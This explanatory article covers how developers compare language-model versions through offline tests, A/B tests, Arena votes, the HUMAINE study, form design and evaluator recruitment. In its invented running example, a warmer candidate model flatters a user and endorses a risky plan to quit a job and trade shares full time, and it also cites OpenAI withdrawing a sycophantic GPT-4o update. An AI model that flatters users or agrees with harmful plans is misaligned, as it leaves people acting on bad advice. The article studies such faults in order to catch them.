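# A/B testing and human preference evaluation of deployed language models

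## The tests a new model version passes through

A/B testing and human preference evaluation both use people to compare versions of a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A version is a specific build of the model or its settings. In a human preference evaluation, people read answers from two versions and say which they prefer. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some live users one version and others another, then compares the outcomes. Developers use the results, along with automatic tests, to decide whether a new version should replace the current one.

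"A/B test" has two meanings in this field. Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) used it for a test in which paid workers talked with two models and picked the more helpful or more harmless reply. Microsoft's *How to Evaluate LLMs* used it in the software industry's usual sense, for an experiment on a product's live users. From here on, "A/B test" means only the experiment on live users, "side-by-side comparison" means the paid exercise, and "evaluator" means the person who judges the replies.

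### Why developers compare versions

Developers often update a model after deploying it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in the year after its launch. Each update involved new post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into an assistant. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. Raising one weight to fix a fault can therefore change other behaviour unintentionally.

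OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them into a single model. Adjustments that each look good alone can still work badly together, and OpenAI's early diagnosis was that this had happened with a GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. The merged model therefore needs its own test against the version it would replace.

Some of that testing needs no human judgement. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers 57 subjects including mathematics, history and law, and a model's score is the share of questions it gets right. Automated scores can still be unreliable. Anthropic found that relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a stray space, could change accuracy by about 5%. Some of its models also got a perfect score of zero on a test of social bias, but they weren't answering the questions. The team had taken the result for progress until a colleague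 asked whether the models were answering.

Most of what people ask an assistant to do has no answer key. Two replies to a request for help with a condolence letter can both be free of errors but differ in length, warmth and tact. In the guide to its comparison tool, the chipmaker NVIDIA says that "a human has to decide" in such cases.

The rest of the discussion uses an invented example, and all its numbers are invented too. A company offers a general-purpose chat assistant with one million weekly users. It has to decide whether to replace the current version, A, with its engineers' candidate, B, which combines more recent training data, fuller explanations and a warmer tone. Each change could help some users and annoy or harm others. A student may welcome an explanation that a hurried programmer has to scroll past, and a warmer tone can lead the model to agree with someone who is wrong.

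### The order of the checks

In one post, OpenAI described the four-part process it used to review ChatGPT updates as of May 2025 and announced changes to that process.

**Offline evaluations** come first. The developer runs the new version on stored sets of prompts and scores the output, without involving live users. OpenAI's sets covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the company treated the scores as a proxy for how useful the model would be. In the running example, engineers would run A and B on the same few thousand prompts, and they could easily repeat this every time they adjusted B. But a fault shows up only if someone included prompts that provoke it, and Microsoft says that offline tests suit early development but cannot assess how a change affects people using the product.

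**Hands-on expert testing** is meant to catch some of what the stored prompts miss. Experienced staff at OpenAI talk with the new model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". They judge whether the replies feel helpful and respectful, and whether they fit the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave. OpenAI concedes that this involves judgement and taste. An expert can notice a problem that nobody had listed in advance, but the results are impressions from a small group, which are hard to weigh against percentages.

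**Safety evaluations** could block a launch. They dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, but also covered the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. For the most capable models, OpenAI also checked whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and used red teaming, in which testers try to draw out harmful behaviour. It was also testing for hallucination (made-up facts) and deception, but used those results more to track overall progress than to block a launch. A new version could therefore pass every blocking check and still serve ordinary, well-meaning users worse than its predecessor.

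**A small A/B test** came last. Once a candidate looked like an improvement and had been through the safety checks, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users. It then looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. Running this test last makes sense as a way to limit harm, since the earlier checks put no users at risk.

Developers can add steps to this sequence. Microsoft recommends running a shadow experiment before users see any change, in which the system feeds each live prompt to both versions but shows users only the current version's answer. Engineers can then compare the versions' speed, computing cost and share of answers that safety filters block, but not how users react to the new answers.

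OpenAI's list has no separate stage for paid side-by-side comparisons, but in 2023 Anthropic named them as its main form of human evaluation. They are slow and expensive because the developer has to pay workers, build an interface and write careful instructions. The results can also vary with the evaluators' motivation, creativity and ability to spot flaws. However, the comparisons give the developer human judgement of open-ended conversation before the product's own users see the new version. The company in the running example therefore runs them after the safety evaluations and before the A/B test.

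### What makes a comparison fair

An A/B test runs both versions over the same period. The people who keep version A are the control group, and the people who get version B are the treatment group. If the company instead released B to everyone and compared this week's usage with last week's, a rise might be due to the start of exams or a competitor's outage rather than to B.

How users are assigned to each group matters just as much. If they could volunteer for B, the keenest would sign up first, and they would probably use any version more than other people do. Instead, a computer assigns each user at random, as if by tossing a coin. In large groups, this roughly balances age, profession, enthusiasm and even traits that nobody has measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the version is the likely cause. This is why Microsoft treats A/B testing as the standard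 way to measure the effect of a change.

A side-by-side comparison needs no separate groups, because each evaluator sees an answer from both versions. Randomization plays a smaller role, such as determining which answer appears on the left.

Blinding means hiding from people which version produced an answer. An evaluator who knows that a reply comes from the new model may expect it to be better and judge it more favorably. Live users in an A/B test normally see no label either, but this blinding is imperfect, because someone who talks to the assistant every day may well notice that its manner has changed.

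Even a fair comparison gives a slightly different result each time someone runs it because of sampling error, the gap between the result in a limited sample and the result the developer would get from everyone. If people have no preference between A and B, each comparison is like a coin toss. In 100 comparisons, B will win between 45 and 55 about seven times in ten. In 10,000 comparisons, that range narrows to between 49.5% and 50.5%. A hundred times as much data makes the range ten times narrower because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The company therefore learns very little if B wins 54 out of 100 comparisons, but can reasonably rule out luck if B wins 5,400 out of 10,000.

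Collecting more responses does not correct for bias in who responds. Microsoft cautions, for example, that few users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down and that those who do are not representative of the rest, so a million clicks could still give a wrong picture of what most users think.

### How a vote on Arena works

The best-known public use of side-by-side comparison is Arena, a website that ranks models by its visitors' votes. It launched as Chatbot Arena in May 2023, according to LMSYS (2024), the research group that ran it with a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, saying it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for "language model". The site now also compares systems that make images and video.

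In Arena's battle mode, described in *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, a visitor types any prompt and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor can ask both models follow-up questions before voting for the better response, calling a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the names only after the vote, then draws new models for the next prompt. According to Arena's *FAQ*, a vote cast once the names are known does not count towards the rankings. Votes from a separate mode in which visitors pick the two models themselves do not count either. Arena turns the valid votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between two scores.

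Developers also use Arena to test models under codenames before release. Google's image model Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, for example, appeared in 2025 as "Nano-Banana". Arena adds a model's score to the public ranking, under its official name, only if the company decides to release the model and the model meets Arena's conditions. A developer can therefore test several variants and publish only one.

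Arena's vote count has grown about a hundredfold since 2024, when LMSYS reported 800,000 votes. In June 2026 its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had collected more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, and had over 10 million visitors a month. Users cast roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because some parts of the site have no voting. Arena's revenue comes from a paid evaluation service for businesses and AI laboratories, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, so its customers include companies whose models it ranks. Arena also ranks agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, using data from their sessions. It counted 160,480 such tasks in one week.

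The company with version B could get many blind judgements from Arena, but they would come from people who chose to visit a comparison site and used their own prompts. These visitors may not want the same things as the people who use the company's assistant.

### Preferences, behaviour and consequences

These tests produce three kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse: what people say they prefer, what they do, and what happens to them as a result.

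A vote on Arena, an evaluator's choice and a thumbs-up are all statements of preference. The thumbs-up records an opinion, even though it is a click inside a product and is logged with everything else users do.

Behavioural measures track what users do without asking for their views, such as whether they return the next day or keep the text the assistant wrote. Microsoft tracks how much users alter a prompt before sending it again, on the reasoning that people who reword a request probably did not get what they needed the first time. Measures like this cover the many users who never rate anything, but they are ambiguous. A long conversation may mean that the user was absorbed, or that the assistant took many attempts to answer a simple question.

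Consequences are harder to observe because most of them happen outside the product, such as whether a student understood the material by the day of the exam or whether a person with chest pain saw a doctor. OpenAI mentions emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour among its concerns, but the signals it listed for its A/B tests (thumbs up or down, side-by-side choices and usage patterns) all measure preference or behaviour. The productivity measures that Microsoft recommends for shared documents, such as the time a user spends editing, come somewhat closer to measuring consequences. But a short editing time could mean either that the writer finished early or that they gave up.

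The three can conflict for the same person. Suppose a user of the invented assistant asks whether to quit a steady job and trade shares full time. Version A lists the risks, while version B, which has a warmer tone, praises the user's courage and offers a plan. The user prefers B's answer, gives it a thumbs-up and returns every day for a month to discuss the plan, so B scores higher on both preference and behaviour. The user's savings run out half a year later, long after the A/B test has ended, and the company's logs don't record this.

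## Deciding what evaluators are asked

If the company asks evaluators only "Which answer is more helpful?", it won't know whether they chose an answer because it solved the problem, was easier to read or made them feel better. The user who wanted to quit a steady job to trade shares would probably have called version B's encouragement helpful, while someone else might use the same word for version A's list of risks.

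A question tied to a purpose, such as "Which answer would you rather have received for this task?", is easier to answer than one about helpfulness in general. Small details of wording still matter. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models. One of PRISM's survey items was about responses that are "factual and informative". A response can be factual without being informative if its facts are correct but useless, so people had to decide which half of the item to answer.

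People also tend to answer whether or not they have an opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people gave answers without holding a view, made one up on the spot or read the same question differently. When Ghafouri's team dropped the least consistent evaluators from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. In experiments reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped evaluators' stated preferences and the evaluators did not notice. The paper suggests, as one remedy, asking people to state their criteria before they choose.

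### Four ways to ask

The simplest format is the **pairwise choice**, in which evaluators see two answers side by side and pick one. Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, used it for a large study called HUMAINE. According to *HUMAINE*, Prolific's introduction to the study, such choices are more reliable than scores on a scale such as 1 to 5. Evaluators can judge the two answers against each other instead of against a standard they have to keep in mind.

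A coarse rating scale can hide differences between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports an experiment with language models as judges. When the judge scored answers one at a time, both answers got the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. When it compared them directly, only 3.9% were ties, and its choices were usually right even where the scores had tied. The percentages may be quite different for people, but people can also give 4 out of 5 to two answers they would not rank equally.

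A pairwise choice doesn't show how much better the winner is. Suppose evaluators prefer model B on nine of ten prompts because its layout is slightly nicer, and prefer model A on the tenth because it warns about a dangerous combination of medicines that B fails to mention. B wins 90% of the comparisons, but few people would want to release it on that basis.

Asking for **strength of preference** addresses this. Evaluators can choose between "slightly better" and "much better", or move a slider. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes a method in which people first pick which of two comparisons is easier to judge. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), evaluators had a fixed budget to spread across prompts and stated how much they would pay for the better answer to each. An evaluator in the example above could put most of the money on the medicine warning. The study collected more than 25,000 such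 judgements, and models trained on them matched human preferences better. Earlier researchers had avoided the approach because they expected noisy answers and extra effort for evaluators. Evaluators may also describe the same strength of preference differently, with one choosing "much better" and another "slightly better".

A **numerical rating** scores each answer separately. PRISM's participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt from 1 to 100. Scoring four answers takes four ratings, while comparing every pair would take six choices. Ratings also show how much a person prefers one answer to another. In PRISM, the gap between the highest- and lowest-rated answers to a prompt was typically 52 points. But people use the scale differently, and some never rate an answer above 70 while others never rate one below it. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each rating only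 with the same person's ratings of other answers to the same prompt. This removes differences in generosity, but the results can't show how good the answers were in absolute terms.

**Yes/no checks** ask about specific faults, such as whether the answer ignored part of the request. Engineers can act on a "yes" more easily than on a score of 63. In *WebDevJudge* (2025), which tested models as judges of web pages, such checks gave more reliable absolute verdicts than multi-point scales. But the checks cover only the faults someone thought to list, and evaluators can't report an error they don't recognize. Two answers can also pass every check even though one is plainly better.

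### What a tie can mean

A "tie" button means evaluators don't have to pick a winner when they don't see one. But a tie can mean that both answers are excellent, that both are useless, or that the evaluator can't tell them apart.

Arena's fourth button, "both are bad", lets voters distinguish pairs in which neither answer is acceptable from other ties. In a public log of about 1.8 million Arena votes, 18.7% were ties and another 17.0% were "both are bad". Without the fourth button, many of the "both are bad" votes would presumably have been recorded as ties.

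A tie may also depend more on the prompt than on the models. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025), Tang, Zhang and colleagues had a model score Arena prompts for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 37% more likely on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, while the gap between the two models' ratings made little difference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), however, reports more ties between closely matched models. If the company fills its test with questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", A and B will tie often, even if they differ on other prompts.

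### Choosing the dimensions

The engineers can't tell from an overall choice whether people liked B for its fuller explanations or its warmer tone. They can ask about each quality separately, but evaluators may not distinguish as many qualities as the developer does.

Prolific had this problem in its pilot for HUMAINE, which *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes in an appendix. Prolific recruited 514 people to match the US population. Each person did six everyday tasks, such as planning a week's meals or following up on a job application, each with a different model. They then rated the experience on 30 qualities, from accuracy and tone to cultural awareness.

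The researchers put the ratings through factor analysis, a method that looks for groups of answers that rise and fall together. If people who rate a model highly on usefulness nearly always rate it highly on effectiveness too, the two questions are probably measuring one thing. The researchers had expected five groups, but the data did not support them. The estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" came out at 1.006. A real correlation cannot exceed 1, so the figure was a sign that the ratings gave no basis for separating the two. The team settled on four dimensions:

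- **Core task performance and reasoning:** how well the model does the task and understands it.
- **Communication style and presentation:** its language, tone, personality and level of detail.
- **Interaction fluidity and adaptiveness:** how smoothly it handles the conversation and responds to what the user says.
- **Trust, ethics and safety:** how reliable, transparent, ethical and safe it seems.

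Even these four dimensions overlap. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, an update with data through June 2026, reports that a single factor explains 65% of the variation across participants' five answers (the four dimensions plus an overall winner). Prolific attributes this to the halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgements of particular qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the effect to 1920 work by the psychologist Thorndike.

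The overlap alone doesn't prove a halo, since a model that reasons well may also explain well. PRISM gives a more specific reason to suspect one. Its participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, but that rating had almost no connection with the density of numbers and names in an answer. Evaluators who haven't checked the facts are rating how accurate an answer looks.

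Separate questions still add information. Prolific sorted 48,864 votes that had a clear winner by whether the four dimensions agreed with the overall choice. In about 42% of them, essentially all the dimensions favoured the winner, and in 41% some favoured the winner while the rest were tied. In the remaining 17%, at least one dimension went against the overall choice. Cases where people preferred one model but trusted the other more were concentrated in topics such as health, law and relationships. A developer would want to know about those cases before release, and the overall choice alone would not have shown them.

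### The HUMAINE study

Petrova and colleagues presented the full study at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Prolific recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK for it and compared 28 models. Prolific aimed to fill 22 demographic groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. One person could belong to several groups and take part once for each. Every group contributed between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. The researchers then reweighted the results to match census data, so that a small group with many participants did not count for more than its share of the population.

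Participants picked their own topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. They had to send at least three messages before judging, and the typical conversation had six. An automatic monitor warned people who typed single words or pasted the same text repeatedly, and the study removed anyone with three warnings, fewer than 1.6% of participants. Sending identical messages kept the two conversations comparable but was slightly artificial, because every follow-up had to make sense as a reply to both models.

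Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, and the researchers estimated a 95.6% probability that it was the best of the 28 models. Below first place, a model's rank depended on what evaluators were asked. xAI's Grok 3 was second on task performance but eighth on both communication and fluidity. Mistral's Magistral Medium was second on fluidity and twelfth on trust.

Rank also depended on the evaluator's age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. Among Britons, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Older people also declared more overall ties (12.5%, against 9.7% for the youngest group).

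In its later update, Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the variation in individuals' judgments. These shifts can still occur because a slight difference between groups, averaged over thousands of people, can move a model several places in the middle of the table, where scores are almost equal. The company should therefore check whether older users dislike B, but it can't predict a particular user's preference from their age.

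The most useful result for designing questions is that HUMAINE participants called a tie 10% of the time on the overall winner but 65% of the time on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may have become similarly safe, or that ordinary conversation gives people little to judge safety by. The second explanation seems at least partly right, since nearly 9% of the conversations were about sports, where answers rarely contain much ethical conduct to compare. Prolific itself suggested that the question may often not have applied, but the form offered only "Model A", "Tie" and "Model B". PRISM did offer "not applicable", and participants chose it 21% of the time for the item about their values in conversations on topics of their own choosing. HUMAINE's trust question also combined reliability, transparency, ethics and safety, so someone who preferred one model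 on some of these and the other model on the rest had no good way to answer.

The tie rate also matters when reading the rankings. A VentureBeat headline gave Gemini 3 Pro a trust score of 69%, up from 16% for Gemini 2.5. That figure is how often the model ranked first for trust, not the share of users who trusted it. A model can often rank first on a question even when most individual comparisons on it are ties.

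Petrova and colleagues also note that their study covered only two countries, used only text and fairly short conversations, and did not control how hard the tasks were. They add that its four dimensions may miss qualities that matter in some settings, such as humour or empathy. The statistical model treats the effects of age, ethnicity and politics as separate and adds them up, although an appendix shows that combinations of them account for up to half of the variation in tie rates between groups in the UK. Some of those combinations have very little data, such as Black supporters of Reform UK, with 26 observations. The ranking also goes out of date quickly. Bhatia (2026) reports in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard* that the leaderboard had 54 models by July 2026.

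### Standards that rise over time

A well-worded question can still mean something different a year later, because people get used to better answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tested this with its PRISM analysis of 1,260,967 blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. It used only pairs of models that had stayed the same, such as dated versions that vendors promise not to alter. If the verdicts on such a pair change, the cause is probably something other than the models.

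For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the period. Among the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose in every pair, and from 15.5% to 23.3% across the group.

People's choices between the two answers were much steadier. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about two thirds of the time. In 2024 this share showed no trend, while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. In 2023 the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points, though on far fewer votes, so the evidence that these choices hold steady comes mainly from 2024.

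Chen and colleagues found that the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts with a single exchange, so harder prompts do not seem to be the cause. The rise was also not just a change in who voted, because voters whom the researchers could follow by network address for at least a month became harsher by 1.90 points a month. People who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The data can't show whether these voters were demanding more or had become better at spotting flaws. They had also chosen to visit a comparison site, so paid evaluators may drift at a different rate.

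Across the whole site, the effect almost cancelled out the improvement in models. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against one from May 2023, yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" rose from 19.4% to 20.6%.

Teams should date every absolute rating and keep a fixed reference model in the test. Suppose (all numbers invented) that evaluators rejected 12% of model A's answers in January and 15% of model B's in July. Over the same period, the rejection rate for an old, unchanged model on similar prompts rose from 20% to 26%. Evaluators' standards seem to have risen by about six points, and subtracting those from B's rate gives 9%, which is better than A's 12%.

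The subtraction assumes that the drift affects every model about equally. Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 unchanged models by estimating the drift from other models' votes and removing it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, although three models still showed a significant increase. Saved answers to saved prompts would be a stricter reference because they also keep the task fixed. The unadjusted 15% is still worth keeping because, if people now need more from an assistant than they did in January, it better reflects how satisfied they are today.

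### The form for versions A and B

The company's evaluators first write one line on what a good answer would need to do. They then read the two unnamed answers and fill in this invented form:

1. Is each answer good enough for what you needed? (Yes or no, for each)
2. Which answer would you rather have received? (Left, right, no difference)
3. If you chose one, how much better is it? (Slightly, clearly, much)
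4. Which answer explained things better for you? (Left, right, no difference, doesn't apply)
5. Which answer had the better tone for this request? (Left, right, no difference, doesn't apply)
6. Did you find anything false or out of date? (Left, right, both, neither, couldn't check) If so, paste the sentence.
7. Did either answer go along with a mistake or a risky plan without pointing out the problem? (Left, right, both, neither, doesn't apply)

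Questions 4 to 6 cover the engineers' three changes, and question 7 checks whether the warmer tone has made B too agreeable.

The first question replaces the "both are bad" button, since answering "no" for both responses means the same thing. Chen and colleagues recommend asking about acceptability separately, but they would pair it with a forced choice. The form keeps "no difference" because people without a preference might otherwise make one up, though this loses some information about slight preferences.

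HUMAINE asked for the overall winner last, and its participants' answers still largely followed a single impression. Here the overall choice comes first, so that the detailed questions don't influence the answer that will matter most for the release. Evaluators may then make their later answers fit that choice. To measure this effect, the company can have half of its evaluators answer questions 4 to 7 first.

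Some evaluators receive fixed prompts about medicines, debt or legal trouble, where an unreliable answer could do harm. These prompts replace a general question about trust. Petrova and colleagues propose specialized scenarios like these for future studies. In one comparison out of twenty, the old reference model replaces A or B. The company records the date with every answer to question 1.

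## Recruiting evaluators and running the comparisons

Once the form is ready, the company must choose who will fill it in. A pharmacist would catch a wrong dose that most users would miss, but a pharmacist's preferences about tone are a poor predictor of what a million users like. Developers draw on five groups of people.

| Evaluators | Cost | What they judge well | Whom they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
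| Crowdworkers | Low | Everyday requests, clarity, tone | A broad public, if the developer sets quotas |
| Trained contractors | Medium, plus training | Long guidelines, applied consistently | Mostly the guidelines |
| Domain experts | High | Accuracy in their own field | Their profession |
| Employees | Time away from other work | Whether the model behaves as intended | The company |
| Volunteer users | Close to nothing per vote | Their own requests | People who like comparing models |

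### Who is in each group

Crowdworkers do short paid tasks on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific's *Your Models Are Outgrowing Your Evaluations* (2026) reports a pool of more than 200,000 verified people in 45 countries. Participants from a large pool can still be unrepresentative. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of legal interpretation, paid about 500 Prolific participants roughly $12 an hour and found them more educated and more liberal than the general population. HUMAINE used quotas and reweighting to address this kind of skew.

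A few people can also produce most of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 20 MTurk workers produced roughly 80% of the data at one stage of an early Anthropic project. Capping the number of comparisons per person prevents this but requires training more people.

Trained contractors usually come through a vendor. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions, recruited through two vendors. Evaluators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and work experience for the programming questions. Scale AI's evaluators mostly called an answer "better", while Translated's more often gave verdicts close to a tie. NVIDIA's researchers suspect that Scale AI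 had trained its people to be decisive, or that Translated's prompts were easier. Either way, a developer that changes vendor between two tests could mistake the effect of that change for a difference between models.

Domain experts are the fastest-changing group. Anthropic was already using them in 2023 to look for national-security risks, and noted that some needed security clearances, which could limit what they were allowed to tell the developer. Companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Turing now supply professionals for more ordinary subjects. Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) lists lawyers, doctors, cooks and osteopaths among Mercor's roughly 30,000 people. *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* (Malone, 2026) reports that such platforms were offering specialists $100 an hour or more by November 2026. Much of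 this work is writing training data and marking criteria, but some is judging answers.

Suppose each comparison takes six minutes (all numbers here are invented). Then 3,000 comparisons cost $4,500 in pay at $15 an hour and $45,000 at $150 an hour. The higher rate makes sense only where an ordinary user couldn't see a model's mistakes.

Employees know what the product is supposed to do. At Meta, user-experience researchers and content specialists judge the company's models, as do outside vendors. But employees' preferences may differ from other people's. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Employees may also recognize the new version's style, which would defeat the blinding.

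The company in the running example recruits 600 crowdworkers who match its users in age and country, plus 20 pharmacists, doctors, debt advisers and lawyers for the fixed prompts on risky subjects (these numbers are also invented). Its own staff try version B first, but their votes don't count. It doesn't use volunteers because they would be self-selected, like Arena's voters.

### Pay and working conditions

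Advertised pay for similar expert work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compared job adverts open to US residents on 4 December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised a median of $300 an hour, while Volga Partners advertised $24.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income either. In a Financial Times profile of Mercor, Staton reported average pay of $95 an hour, up to $375 for radiologists, and total payments of about $2 million a day to some 30,000 experts. That is $67 per person per day, or about 40 minutes of work at the average rate. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (The Star, August 2026) reported a total of more than $4 million a day for the same number of people, which is still only about $133 each.

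The work can also stop without notice. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a pseudonymous writer, Katya, who had lost her content-marketing work to AI. Mercor required her to install monitoring software, and the managers never named the client. Two days after she started, the project was paused and later cancelled. In her next job, she judged a chatbot's tone and whether it followed instructions in conversations with real users. The induction began at 6.30 on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was due to sign the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Moneywise's *Workers are treated like cattle* reports similar complaints about surveillance from other contractors.

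These individual accounts don't show what share of contractors have such experiences. The experiences matter for the quality of the test as well as for the workers, since an exhausted person who fears losing the job will probably read less carefully and may not report that an instruction makes no sense. Anthropic's early project gave workers a way to report problems. MTurk workers, who were paid per task, pointed out that some models responded more slowly, and the researchers raised the pay. If B were slower than A and the company paid per comparison, waiting for B would cost the evaluators money, and some might rate B lower because of it.

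The vendors for HelpSteer3 describe better arrangements. Scale AI says it posts its rates openly and runs an anonymous hotline, and Translated says its active annotators earn at least their local minimum wage and can appeal against bad ratings.

Some evaluators also have to read disturbing text. In its 2023 essay, Anthropic listed this risk of red teaming among the limits of human evaluation. Red-teamers in the 2022 project had to pick the more harmful of two answers at each step, and the conversation continued from that answer, so it tended to become more harmful. The researchers warned people beforehand and often invited them to switch to ordinary requests. Wang and colleagues instead removed potentially unsafe prompts before anyone saw them. That protects evaluators, but the data can't show how a model handles such prompts. The company therefore runs a separate session for these prompts,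 which evaluators can decline or leave without losing pay.

Hiring experts has eased one of the problems Anthropic described, evaluators' limited ability to spot flaws, but at a much higher price. Someone still has to decide how much unhelpfulness is acceptable, another problem Anthropic described, because a model can avoid harm by refusing to help.

### A session from start to finish

Prompts for a session can come from the evaluators, public logs, or the developer's own traffic. Evaluators who write their own prompts know what they wanted and can tell whether they got it, but each person tests something different. Prompts from public logs are easy to reuse. Wang's team drew on WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations, and balanced its sample by topic and complexity. The developer's own traffic is closest to actual use, but evaluators have to guess what the original user wanted,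 and the prompts may contain private information.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta develops the models behind the AI characters that people create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta works mainly from its own traffic. It filters out private and unsafe material, thins out near-duplicates and limits each character to 3% of the sample, because a few very popular characters could otherwise dominate.

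Instructions to evaluators vary in detail. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 mostly let workers decide what "helpful" meant, but did tell them that lying isn't helpful. The researchers didn't expect much fact-checking, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. The HelpSteer3 guidelines are far more detailed. They encourage web searches, ban AI tools and call for a reason of 10 to 50 words with every choice. Detailed instructions probably make evaluators more consistent, but they also replace some of the evaluators' own preferences with the developer's. The company gives its experts long instructions on checking facts and gives its crowdworkers little more than what is on the form.

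Practice items show whether people have understood the task. For an earlier dataset in the same series, NVIDIA admitted only people who passed a training course and trial assignments. A practice item should have a defensible right answer, as it does when one of the two replies gets a date wrong. If the company failed everyone who disliked warm replies, it would bias the results toward warm replies.

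In the real comparisons, the screen hides the versions' names, and the computer randomly chooses which answer goes on the left. Evaluators may still favour the left-hand side, but randomizing spreads the benefit evenly between A and B and makes the habit measurable. In HelpSteer3, evaluators chose on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second answer much better), and the average was −0.003, so any overall lean towards one side was tiny.

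The company mixes attention checks in with the real pairs. For instance, one answer in a pair might respond to a different prompt, and an evaluator who prefers it probably isn't reading. A language model would pass that check easily, so the company needs other ways to catch evaluators who have a model do the work for them.

### Evaluators who use AI to answer

If evaluators ask a chatbot which answer is better, the company measures the chatbot's preferences instead of theirs. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) looked for chatbot use in a survey about drones. In the summer of 2025, 250 people took the survey and were paid $15 an hour. The researchers' software logged keystrokes, copying and pasting. They flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten from elsewhere, anyone who pasted text as many times as there were open questions, and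 anyone who admitted using AI.

In the same five-minute survey, 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk were flagged for suspected AI use. About 41% of the MTurk participants also had closely related network addresses, a possible sign of coordination. Each group had only about 50 people, and nobody knows for certain who used AI, but the gap is too large to be chance.

Some common safeguards worked badly. Suspected AI users took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else, so removing the fastest participants would have missed most of them. The difference in time was not statistically significant. When the researchers blocked pasting on MTurk, suspected AI use fell but was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of responses were now useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question. On Prolific, asking participants not to use AI reduced the number flagged from four in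 50 to none, but this change is too small to be strong evidence that the request worked.

Odd questions were more revealing. When asked the shape of a red ball, 80% of suspected AI users answered "sphere" or "spherical", while most other people said "round" or "circle". When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected users named a scientist, but only one other person did. An ordinary comprehension question also helped, since only 67% of suspected users answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the rest. This was surprising because current chatbots answered it correctly. The suspected users may have used AI for the writing and clicked carelessly through everything else.

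These methods only partly work for side-by-side comparisons, because an evaluator can photograph the screen, ask a chatbot and click "left" without pasting anything. Asking for a short written reason, as NVIDIA did, at least gives the company some typing to examine. Software agents that fill in whole forms are a newer problem, although *Generative Gap Filling* cites a test with a video question that 98% of Prolific participants passed, compared with only 17% of agents.

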